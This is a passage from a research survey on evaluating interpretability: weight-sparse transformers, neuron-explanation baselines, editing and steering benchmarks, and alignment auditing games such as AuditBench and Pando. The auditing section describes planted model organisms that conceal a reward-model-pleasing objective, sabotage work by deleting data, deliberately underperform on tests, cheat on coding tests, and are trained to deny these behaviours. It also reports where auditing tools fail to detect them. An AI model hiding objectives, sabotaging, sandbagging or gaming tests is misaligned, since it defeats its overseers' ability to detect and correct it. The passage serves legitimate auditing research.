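Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule holds brings the loss back to 2.001. Recovery is then 0.9. If restoring the weight everywhere else instead brings the loss only to 2.009, the same formula gives an "inverse" of 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which here is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

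A rule that is always true would get a perfect score, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any rule that holds for more than half of the tokens. That limit is generous, because restoring a weight where it has no effect doesn't lower the score. A rule that covers 40% of the text can pass even if the weight matters on only 1% of it. But most of the rules just check for particular tokens, which suggests that many are narrower than the limit allows.

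The method has two advantages over ordinary explanation scores. A computer can run the rule directly, so no second language model has to interpret a vague phrase. The score also depends on whether the weight affects the model's predictions. This helps protect against the problem that Heap and colleagues found, because an untrained network has no good predictions to damage.

The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each rule on the text used to write it, then on new text, and finally on ten more samples of new text. The robust rate includes only weights whose average score over the ten samples reliably passes.

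| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones on one sample of new text. The July paper's abstract gives 12–31%. The robust rates are lower but show a clearer difference between sparse and dense models, because most of the dense models' successes failed under repeated testing. Replacing the explainer with another language model changed the percentages by up to about 30 points but did not change the order of the four models. Percentages from studies with different explainers are therefore not comparable.

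The fairest comparison is between the two story models from the February 2026 replication of OpenAI's work, which have the same architecture and training text. They are probably not equally capable, since Gao and colleagues found that sparsity harms capability at a fixed size.

Most of the practical advantage also comes from having fewer weights to read. About one weight in 50 is nonzero in the sparse story model, so a part with 50,000 weights in the dense model has about 1,000 nonzero weights in the sparse one. At the robust rates, 49,250 weights would remain unexplained in the dense model and 904 in the sparse one, a ratio of about 54. Sparsity alone would give a ratio of 50, so the higher share of interpretable weights accounts only for the increase from 50 to about 54.

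The study adds evidence that circuit sizes cannot, because it samples weights without first choosing a task. It also found detail that a label for a whole neuron would miss. For example, one neuron in the code model is active on numbers, and the rules for its nine input weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits. But the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. They are also Python functions that look at a few neighbouring tokens, so they can't express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person". Some weights may have failed only because their role was too abstract for the rules.

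### A higher baseline

Single weights may be the wrong thing to explain in a dense network, because each usually has a tiny effect, so the low rates for dense models do not show that those models are hard to understand. Neurons are the obvious alternative, and estimates of how many are interpretable have changed a great deal. OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. A recent estimate from Cammarata, who had started that project, is about 90% for the neuron poles of Qwen3-32B. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

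Separating the positive and negative poles matters because a neuron in this kind of model multiplies two numbers to get its activation, which can be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another. An explainer given both kinds of text together has to describe two concepts at once, and its description will probably score badly.

The two percentages come from different models, tools and standards, so they do not show that networks became fifty times easier to read. Cammarata also warns that the new figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata regards these responses as related to the neuron's main job, which is reasonable for someone who wants a general picture of the network, but someone using the neuron to detect mentions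 of the *Titanic* would count them as false alarms.

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description written by AI agents, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the test used random text for comparison, so a vague description could also pass. Two other tests were harder. Predicted activations repaired 73% of the restorable damage from removing a neuron, at least where it was strongly active. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

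These successes mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend that focus by showing that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the network they studied raised the loss by only 2.9%. Weak activations contribute little to predicting ordinary text. But they could still matter for rare behaviours, which auditors are often looking for and which would barely affect an average over ordinary text.

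A version of Bolukbasi and colleagues' problem also arises here. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, the "experts". Each neuron therefore receives only some of the tokens, and may look selective because the router has already sorted them. inneratom-ai found signs of this in two other models, where neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm grouped the tokens in place of the router. This check has not yet been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

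Shone and Dunlap raise the baseline in another way, by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the answer "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, though the two topics have no obvious connection. An existing automated description of the neuron's inputs does not mention John. Scores that test only when a neuron is active can therefore make a neuron with a simple effect look as if it responds to unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap's low figure for unrelated concepts, about 1%, comes from judging neurons by their effects.

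These findings limit how large a gain a new training method can show. With softmax linear units, the share of interpretable neurons rose by about 25 percentage points. If better tools found one main function for 90% of the ordinary model's neurons by the same standard, no method could improve on that by more than 10 points. Researchers proposing a new method should analyze the ordinary model with the best tools available, which now means separating the poles and looking at outputs as well as inputs. For weight-sparse models, they should compare the sparse model's weights with both the dense model's neurons and its weights.

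The new baseline is uncertain, and inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure. Readable neurons are also not always the best tool for a task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

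### How neurons combine

Even correct labels for every neuron would not show how the neurons work together. Suppose two models each have one neuron for weapons and one for requests for instructions. The first model refuses to answer when both neurons are active, and the second refuses when either is. The labels and their scores could be identical, but only the second model would refuse to explain how to bake bread. To find the difference, a reader has to know how later parts of the network use the two activations.

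Real behaviours involve many more neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons controls one grammatical behaviour. A person can read 100 labels, but the list does not explain how the neurons produce the behaviour. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them stood for concepts related to the fact.

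Weight-sparse training may still have an advantage if ordinary neurons are already readable, but the case for it then depends mainly on whether fewer connections make combinations of neurons easier to follow. Researchers cannot test this with explanation scores for single neurons. They could instead give human or automated readers the labels and connections of a whole circuit from each model, sparse and ordinary, and ask them to predict the circuit's output on new inputs.

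## Evidence from editing and steering

People who understand how the parts of a network work together should be able to predict what happens if they change one part. Researchers often test an explanation by changing the part they think is responsible for a behaviour and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) cites many studies that do this. Researchers can edit the weights permanently or steer the model by altering its activations while it runs. Both test more than ablation, which shows only that something depends on a part. Setting the part to a chosen value also tests what that value means.

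### Effect, generalisation and side effects

An edit can succeed on one prompt and still be a poor edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore use three scores for edits that replace one fact with another. Suppose researchers want a model to complete "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in" with "Sweden". If *p* is the probability of "Sweden" before the edit and *p*\* the probability afterwards, then

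rewrite score = (*p*\* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts, so it measures generalisation. The neighbourhood score measures side effects on similar subjects whose answers should not change:

neighbourhood score = 1 − |*p*\* − *p*| / (0.5 + |*p* − 0.5|)

It is 1 if the probability stays the same and 0 if it changes as much as possible. The numbers below are invented.

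| Prompt | "Sweden" before | "Sweden" after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reworded | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| About another Spanish university | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The edit's apparent success in the first row depends partly on the exact wording, and the edit also makes the model place other universities in Sweden. One would expect neither if the researchers had found where the model stores this particular fact.

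### Correcting a concept

Concept bottlenecks allow a simple version of the test. *Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a network that takes a knee X-ray, predicts ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and uses them to predict how severe the arthritis is. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the image, they can correct that value and the network will compute a new prediction. In simulations of such corrections, fixing some of the wrong concepts made the bottleneck models substantially more accurate than a standard model.

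Accurate concept predictions do not guarantee that corrections will work. The researchers also trained a network to predict bird species and bird attributes side by side. It had the lowest species error in the study (16.2%, against 17.5% for the standard model), but correcting an attribute could not change the predicted species, because that prediction did not depend on the predicted attributes. The bottleneck models had species errors of 19.9% to 24.3%, depending on the training method, so corrections had to reduce the error by between 2 and 7 percentage points to match the standard model. There was no such gap on X-rays.

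A gain from corrections is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the person adds information that the model did not have. If someone corrects every concept, the first half of the network, which processes the image, no longer affects the answer. The gain shows that the second half uses the concept values roughly as their names suggest, but it does not show how the first half produced them. The gain would be largest if the first half produced random values. For the bird photographs, the researchers used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so a correction taken from those labels would also reveal something about the species.

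Concept leakage can make a true correction harmful. In the digit experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, both concepts were always false, so correcting them would give the second half of the model the same input for every image, and accuracy would fall from 69% to about 50%. A drop in accuracy after true corrections is therefore a useful warning of leakage. *Concept Bottleneck Models* adds that researchers shouldn't expect meaningful results from correcting concepts that the model predicts badly.

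### Steering a dense model through a sparse one

Sparse connections could make edits easier to plan. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work by Wong and colleagues (2021), who made only the final layer's weights sparse. This helps with debugging: if a classifier's score for a class depends on ten features instead of thousands, a person can inspect all ten, find one that should not affect the score, and calculate how the score will change before deleting it. But the earlier layers remain just as hard to interpret, so another of the ten features may still carry the information that the deletion was meant to remove.

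Gao and colleagues tried to use a weight-sparse model to control an ordinary dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps that translate the activations of one model into those of the other before each attention and feed-forward layer. Part of the training objective was for runs that switch between the two models partway through to give the same predictions as the dense model. The researchers could then change the activation of a node in a sparse circuit and translate that change into the dense model.

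Gao and colleagues report two tests, both with four-layer models. In the first, they chose a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, gave the models a string that opened with a double quote, and set the channel to its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The second test used Python, where a line such as "while True" ends with a colon but "return True" does not. Setting another channel to its "while" value on a "return" line made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker. They describe this as partially editing the dense model's representation.

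A meaning read off one model predicted the direction of a change in another, which is a good sign. But the researchers chose both nodes by hand, they call the work preliminary, and both results concern only the intended effect. It would help to know whether the second edit also changed tokens unrelated to colons. It would also help to compare the results with steering along a direction computed from the dense model alone, by subtracting its average activations on "return" lines from those on "while" lines. If that worked just as well, the sparse model would have contributed little to controlling the dense one, although it might still have helped someone find the feature.

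### Why a successful edit may not confirm the explanation

Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed in places that seem to have little to do with the fact being edited. They studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. To locate each fact, they used a method called causal tracing:

1. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and recorded its activations. The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
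2. They added noise to the embedding of "Space Needle", and the probability fell to 0.001.
3. They put the original activations back in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the probability returned.

If restoring some layers brings the answer back, those layers carry information about the fact. The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to rewrite each fact at various layers, and compared the results with those from restoring layers.

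The correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained much less, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They still think causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but an edit may work best elsewhere, since an edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit does not confirm that the fact was stored in that layer.

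Wang and Veitch showed that comparison with random heads, a common control, can also fail. They used probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Then they steered the model by adding the average difference between the two kinds of activation. This made answers more truthful and worked far better at the chosen heads than at random ones (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Most readers would accept that as evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

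The advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the edit to favour true answers while confining it to a given set of heads. Random heads were then often as good as the chosen ones, and nearly as good as training all the heads together. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of those five had scored well with the probes. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage only on multiple-choice questions.

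The simple edit had favoured the chosen heads partly because the researchers computed it from the same activations they had used to choose those heads. A random control is therefore fair only if the random location gets an edit tuned just as carefully. Both studies used older models and fairly simple behaviours, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems. The need for a fair control still applies, because an optimiser can often find a way to produce a behaviour from a location that normally plays no special part in it.

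### Simple baselines for steering

Interpretability researchers also present steering as a practical benefit, which invites comparison with simply asking the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made this comparison for 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The models answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring a concept into the answer. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

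3 / (1/*concept* + 1/*instruction* + 1/*fluency*)

which is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1, and counts as 0 if any rating is 0. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Finetuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
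| Difference of average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting clearly performed best. For interpretability claims, the gap between the detection and steering results may matter more. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Good results with probes therefore don't show what an edit will do.

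Later results for autoencoders are less negative. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching them with the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. With the best-matching features, steering came close to the LoRA result in AxBench, though it still trailed prompting. The labels were based mainly on when a feature was active, but they also predicted its effect on the output, which is encouraging. However, Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage", and their result is weak evidence about the typical feature because it comes from the best matches.

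*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared methods on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. Prompting and finetuning were better than steering at adding a concept but worse at removing one. When steering succeeded in adding a concept, it considerably reduced fluency and instruction-following.

If prompting outperforms editing or steering, that counts heavily against a claim that the new model is easier to control, but much less against a claim that it is easier to understand. As Jørgensen and Hansen point out, developers train these models to follow instructions. Someone can also write a good prompt without knowing anything about a model's internals.

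### Errors by the judge

These comparisons also depend on the language model that rates the answers. In one example from *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), researchers steered a model towards accepting changes to itself. At high strength the answer became garbled, and the judge gave it 0 out of 2 for fluency, but still rated it +3 on a scale from −5 to +5 for the intended behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of the concept "evil". Jørgensen and Hansen found the opposite error, in which texts on the right topic got a concept score of 0.

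*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that a judge's labels matched human ones 94% of the time. The judge only had to sort answers into normal, related to the concept, or corrupted, which is easier than grading them. A high average can also hide concentrated errors. For the concept "evil", the judge's mistakes came mostly at low steering strengths, where they made weak steering look effective. If two training methods produce models that break down in different ways when steered, the judge's errors may favour one of them.

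### Steerling-8B's steering results

Steerling-8B has a learned direction for each named concept. Madsen and colleagues argue that this makes it better suited to steering than ordinary models, whose directions researchers have to estimate. To steer the model, they add a concept's direction to its activations from a certain layer onward, scaled so that the direction's largest direct effect on any output token's score is the same for every concept.

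The evaluation used a version of the AxBench test adapted to 72 randomly chosen concepts. A judge, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, rated each text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for quality. The score was the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, after main training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompted, after main training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
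| Steered, after main training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steered, after second stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main training, steering brought out concepts more strongly than prompting did but scored lower overall. Most of prompting's advantage was in quality, where it also beat the unsteered model by a wide margin, perhaps because a prompt gives the model something definite to write about. More worryingly, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly Madsen and colleagues pushed them. They explain that training had never included such a push.

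The second stage therefore included short phases of steering practice. One added loss trained the concept unit to become active when the researchers injected its direction, and another trained the model to produce words typical of the concept. In a smaller experiment, Madsen and colleagues ran the same extra training with and without these phases. The concept score rose from 1.072 to 1.208 without them and to 1.244 with them, so most of the gain came from the extra training itself. The steering phases mainly improved quality, from 0.989 to 1.139.

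Taking the harmonic mean of averages also inflates the score. If one text scores 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, even though each text scores 0 on one measure. When Madsen and colleagues computed the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, the score was 0.963 instead of 1.148.

These results show that the concept directions affect what the model writes. They are weak evidence that people understand the model better, because the training directly rewarded the response that the test measures. The test also didn't include an ordinary model for comparison. For a fair comparison, that model would also have needed training to respond to a fixed set of directions, and it might have learned to respond just as well.

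### Predicting an edit before making it

People can also predict a side effect of steering Steerling-8B from the weights of its last layer. Subtracting the contribution of the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from the score of every output token would suppress the concept, but it would also raise the scores of tokens to which the concept contributes negatively, including unrelated ones such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract the contribution only where it is positive.

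Predictions like this are good evidence that someone understands the step they are editing, but this step is easy. An ordinary language model also ends in a linear layer, so researchers can do much the same calculation there for any direction. A training method has an advantage only if people can predict the effects of edits made earlier in the model, where many later layers transform the change before it reaches the output.

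To test this, researchers could write down an edit's expected effects before making it, much as Gao and colleagues worked out how the bracket-counting circuit would fail before testing it. A second team would do the same for an equally capable ordinary model, with the same time, labelled data and number of tuning attempts. The hypothetical results below show the share of answers that change.

| Questions | New model: predicted | New model: observed | Ordinary model: predicted | Ordinary model: observed |
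|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70% | 68% | 95% | 94% |
| Target, reworded | 65% | 66% | 95% | 55% |
| Similar subjects | 10% | 12% | 0% | 30% |

The edit to the ordinary model has the larger intended effect, so a benchmark that scored only the first row would rank it higher. But the first team's predictions are off by less than 2 percentage points on average and the second team's by about 24, so the new model is the one whose parts people understood, even though its edit was weaker and also had side effects.

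This design also partly answers the objection from Hase and colleagues. Tuning can produce the intended effect almost anywhere in a network, but there is no reason to expect it to produce the particular side effects that an explanation predicts. If the tuning also penalises side effects on a known list of questions, the predictions must cover behaviours not on the list. The researchers should also randomly select which nodes to edit, because hand-picking them would hide failures like the one-third of Steerling-8B's concepts that never responded.

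## Evidence from audits for planted behaviours

An edit tests an explanation that somebody already has. Safety auditors usually start without one, because they have to find out whether a model has a harmful tendency before they can explain it. Researchers study this search with audit games. They train a model, called a model organism, to have an unusual behaviour, then ask an auditor who does not know what it is to find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that planting the behaviour provides a ground truth for scoring the auditor.

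Researchers measure what a tool contributes by running the game with and without it. The difference in success rate is the tool's uplift, which is similar to the simulation gain in studies with people. White-box tools read or change a model's internals, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. If auditors do as well with black-box tools as with white-box tools, access to the internals has not helped them with that task, even if the internals look informative.

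### Games with human teams

Much of the later work builds on a game that Marks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a language model the objective of pleasing its reward model, the system that grades answers during training, and trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, and according to Szablewski and colleagues, the teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

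The game showed that people can find a concealed objective in a language model, and that interpretability tools can be part of a successful search. Four teams were too few to show how much any one tool helped. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Even if only two of the four teams had used a particular tool, and only those two had succeeded, that split would occur by chance one time in six.

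Black-box access is not always enough to detect a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which auditors who saw only inputs and outputs could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

To reveal false alarms, a game also needs some models without the planted behaviour. Anthropic ran a blind game with five models, three of which had learned to sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, had to predict which models were saboteurs. An auditor who always suspects sabotage would catch all three but also wrongly flag the other two.

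Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot play again. Bricken and colleagues therefore had AI agents play the game from Marks and colleagues, and later studies use agents to run hundreds of audits for each tool.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to build 56 models that cover 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

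The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against disclosure produced 56 models.

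The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target in every condition, and in most it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent audited every model 16 times in each condition, for a total of 896 audits per condition.

| Tools | Success |
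|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In the second method, it writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in prefilling, it continues an answer that the auditor has begun. A helper model automates these methods by writing up to 100 varied prompts, running them all and returning the results, and the same methods added nothing without this automation.

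The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, to show which tokens they favour. Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

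| Behaviour planted with | Training against disclosure | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | within 1 point of zero |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Someone who tested only the models in the first row would have concluded that white-box tools help. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training, so tuning may explain part of the difference in results between the milder and stronger training.

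The success of text completion also depends on how the behaviour was planted. It reached 86.6% on models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour can easily produce another, which an auditor then only has to read. On models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat. If a dangerous behaviour arose during ordinary training, there might be no such documents for the model to imitate.

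These success rates do not carry over directly to real audits. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. Since any of ten guesses could count, some successes on obvious behaviours such as flattery may be luck. The base model also had quirks, and an auditor would get no credit for finding them. These weaknesses affect the absolute success rates more than the comparison between tools.

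### Tools that work alone but do not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a language model received only a tool's output and named ten possible behaviours. In another, a judge given the true behaviour decided whether individual outputs were strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often did not make audits more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it.

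Agents never used text completion, a useful tool, in two-thirds of the audits that offered it without automation. When agents used prefilling, they often made the target begin with words it would probably have produced anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated the false confessions. Another tool supplied summaries of 50 suspicious conversations that an automated tester had collected beforehand. Agents that read them asked the target about a third as many questions of their own, and overall success fell to 30.9%. The summaries did help with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which agents found in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone.

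The third difficulty was forming the right hypothesis from the evidence. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder produced features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are directly relevant to this behaviour, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the cheating. A judge who already knew the answer would count the same features as good evidence, so a test with an informed judge can make a tool look more useful than it is.

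White-box tools helped in some cases. One target is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and given the milder training against disclosure. With the sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With the activation oracle it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with automated prefilling and also in 15 with automated text completion, neither of which requires access to the internals.

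A better auditor might use the white-box tools more effectively, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But a better auditor might also need the tools less, so it would not necessarily show more uplift.

### Pando and the model's own explanations

An auditor who succeeds with a white-box tool may have learned something from the model's internals, or the tool may only have led them to ask better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this ambiguity the elicitation confounder and presents an experiment that controls what the model reveals about itself.

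In one study, researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. The inputs describe a car someone might buy, a film someone might watch or a request that might violate a policy. Each input has ten fields, such as a car's colour and price. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. For example, a model might report a violation only when logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

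The models fall into three groups of 240. One group learned to follow each answer with a faithful explanation of the rule, and another learned only to answer. The third learned to give the right answer with a false explanation, taken from a different rule that uses none of the same fields.

The auditor, GPT-5.1, saw ten random inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output on those inputs. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the percentage of the model's answers predicted correctly. The 90% margins of error are a little over two percentage points.

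| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Reading the explanations worked better than any white-box tool when the explanations were faithful. When they were missing or false, gradients and relevance patching (a refined gradient method) raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points. The other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

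Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tools measure. For the car models, they used each tool's output to score each field's importance, then examined what the scores depended on. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained an extra 56% of the variance with relevance patching, but only about 2% with the logit lens, for which 47% depended on which field it was. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read about a field, such as the car's colour, and not whether that field affected the answer.

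The gain in accuracy is less impressive when compared with another baseline in the study. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without access to the internals, scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three groups. These scores are close to those of relevance patching, and practically equal in the group with false explanations. The program had an advantage because it searched only for decision trees, and the rule was a decision tree. Still, its scores suggest that GPT-5.1 did not extract everything it could from the examples, and that the tool partly made up for this.

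Relevance patching was clearly better at identifying the fields in the rule. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which is high only if the auditor names most of the right fields and few wrong ones. Without explanations, the auditor scored 61.6 from the examples alone and 78.4 with relevance patching, and the program scored 68.0. For finding out whether a model takes the level of oversight into account, this result matters more than accuracy, which also depends on exact thresholds.

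Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent try to improve the method for about 25 hours. After 78 experiments, the best version was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching. The agent found no new source of information in the model, although the task was much simpler than a real audit.

### How much a white-box tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the benefit of a white-box tool. Let *D* be the examples the auditor has seen, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which also sees *X*. Then

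0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the examples, the explanation and the new input. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The lower limit holds because the best predictor can always ignore the tool. The upper limit follows from the predictor's choice of the more probable answer, which makes its expected accuracy the probability of that answer. On average, the tool cannot raise this accuracy by more than it shifts the probability of "yes". By Pinsker's inequality, that shift is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities. The average of that divergence is the mutual information.

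Suppose the examples and the explanation leave a 60% probability of "yes" for every new input. The best predictor always says "yes" and is right 60% of the time. A tool then changes the probability to 80% for half of the inputs and to 40% for the other half. The predictor now says "yes" to the first half and "no" to the second, so its accuracy is (80% + 60%)/2, or 70%. The mutual information is about 0.086 nats, which limits the gain in accuracy to √0.043, or about 21 points. The actual gain is 10 points.

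If the tool only repeats what the auditor could work out from the conversation, the mutual information is zero and so is the possible gain, so even a beautiful picture of a model's internals may add nothing to a prediction. But the formula rules out little unless the tool provides almost no new information, because a gain of five points requires only 0.005 nats (less than a hundredth of a bit) per answer.

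The limit also applies to a perfect predictor. Real auditors are imperfect, so a tool can help them by highlighting something already in the examples. The measured gains in *Pando* could therefore exceed the limit without contradicting the proof, and the gains alone don't establish that the tool revealed anything new. In the group with faithful explanations, the auditors with white-box tools did not also receive the explanations. That comparison shows that the explanations were more useful than the tools, but it doesn't show that the tools would have added nothing to the explanations.

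### The same behaviour can be easy or hard to read

In AuditBench, the way researchers planted a behaviour made a large difference, but they did not match the models on how strongly each showed its behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 models with harmless quirks from two base models with about a billion weights each. They did match the strength of the quirks, nearly all to within 6 percentage points of a reference version with the same quirk.

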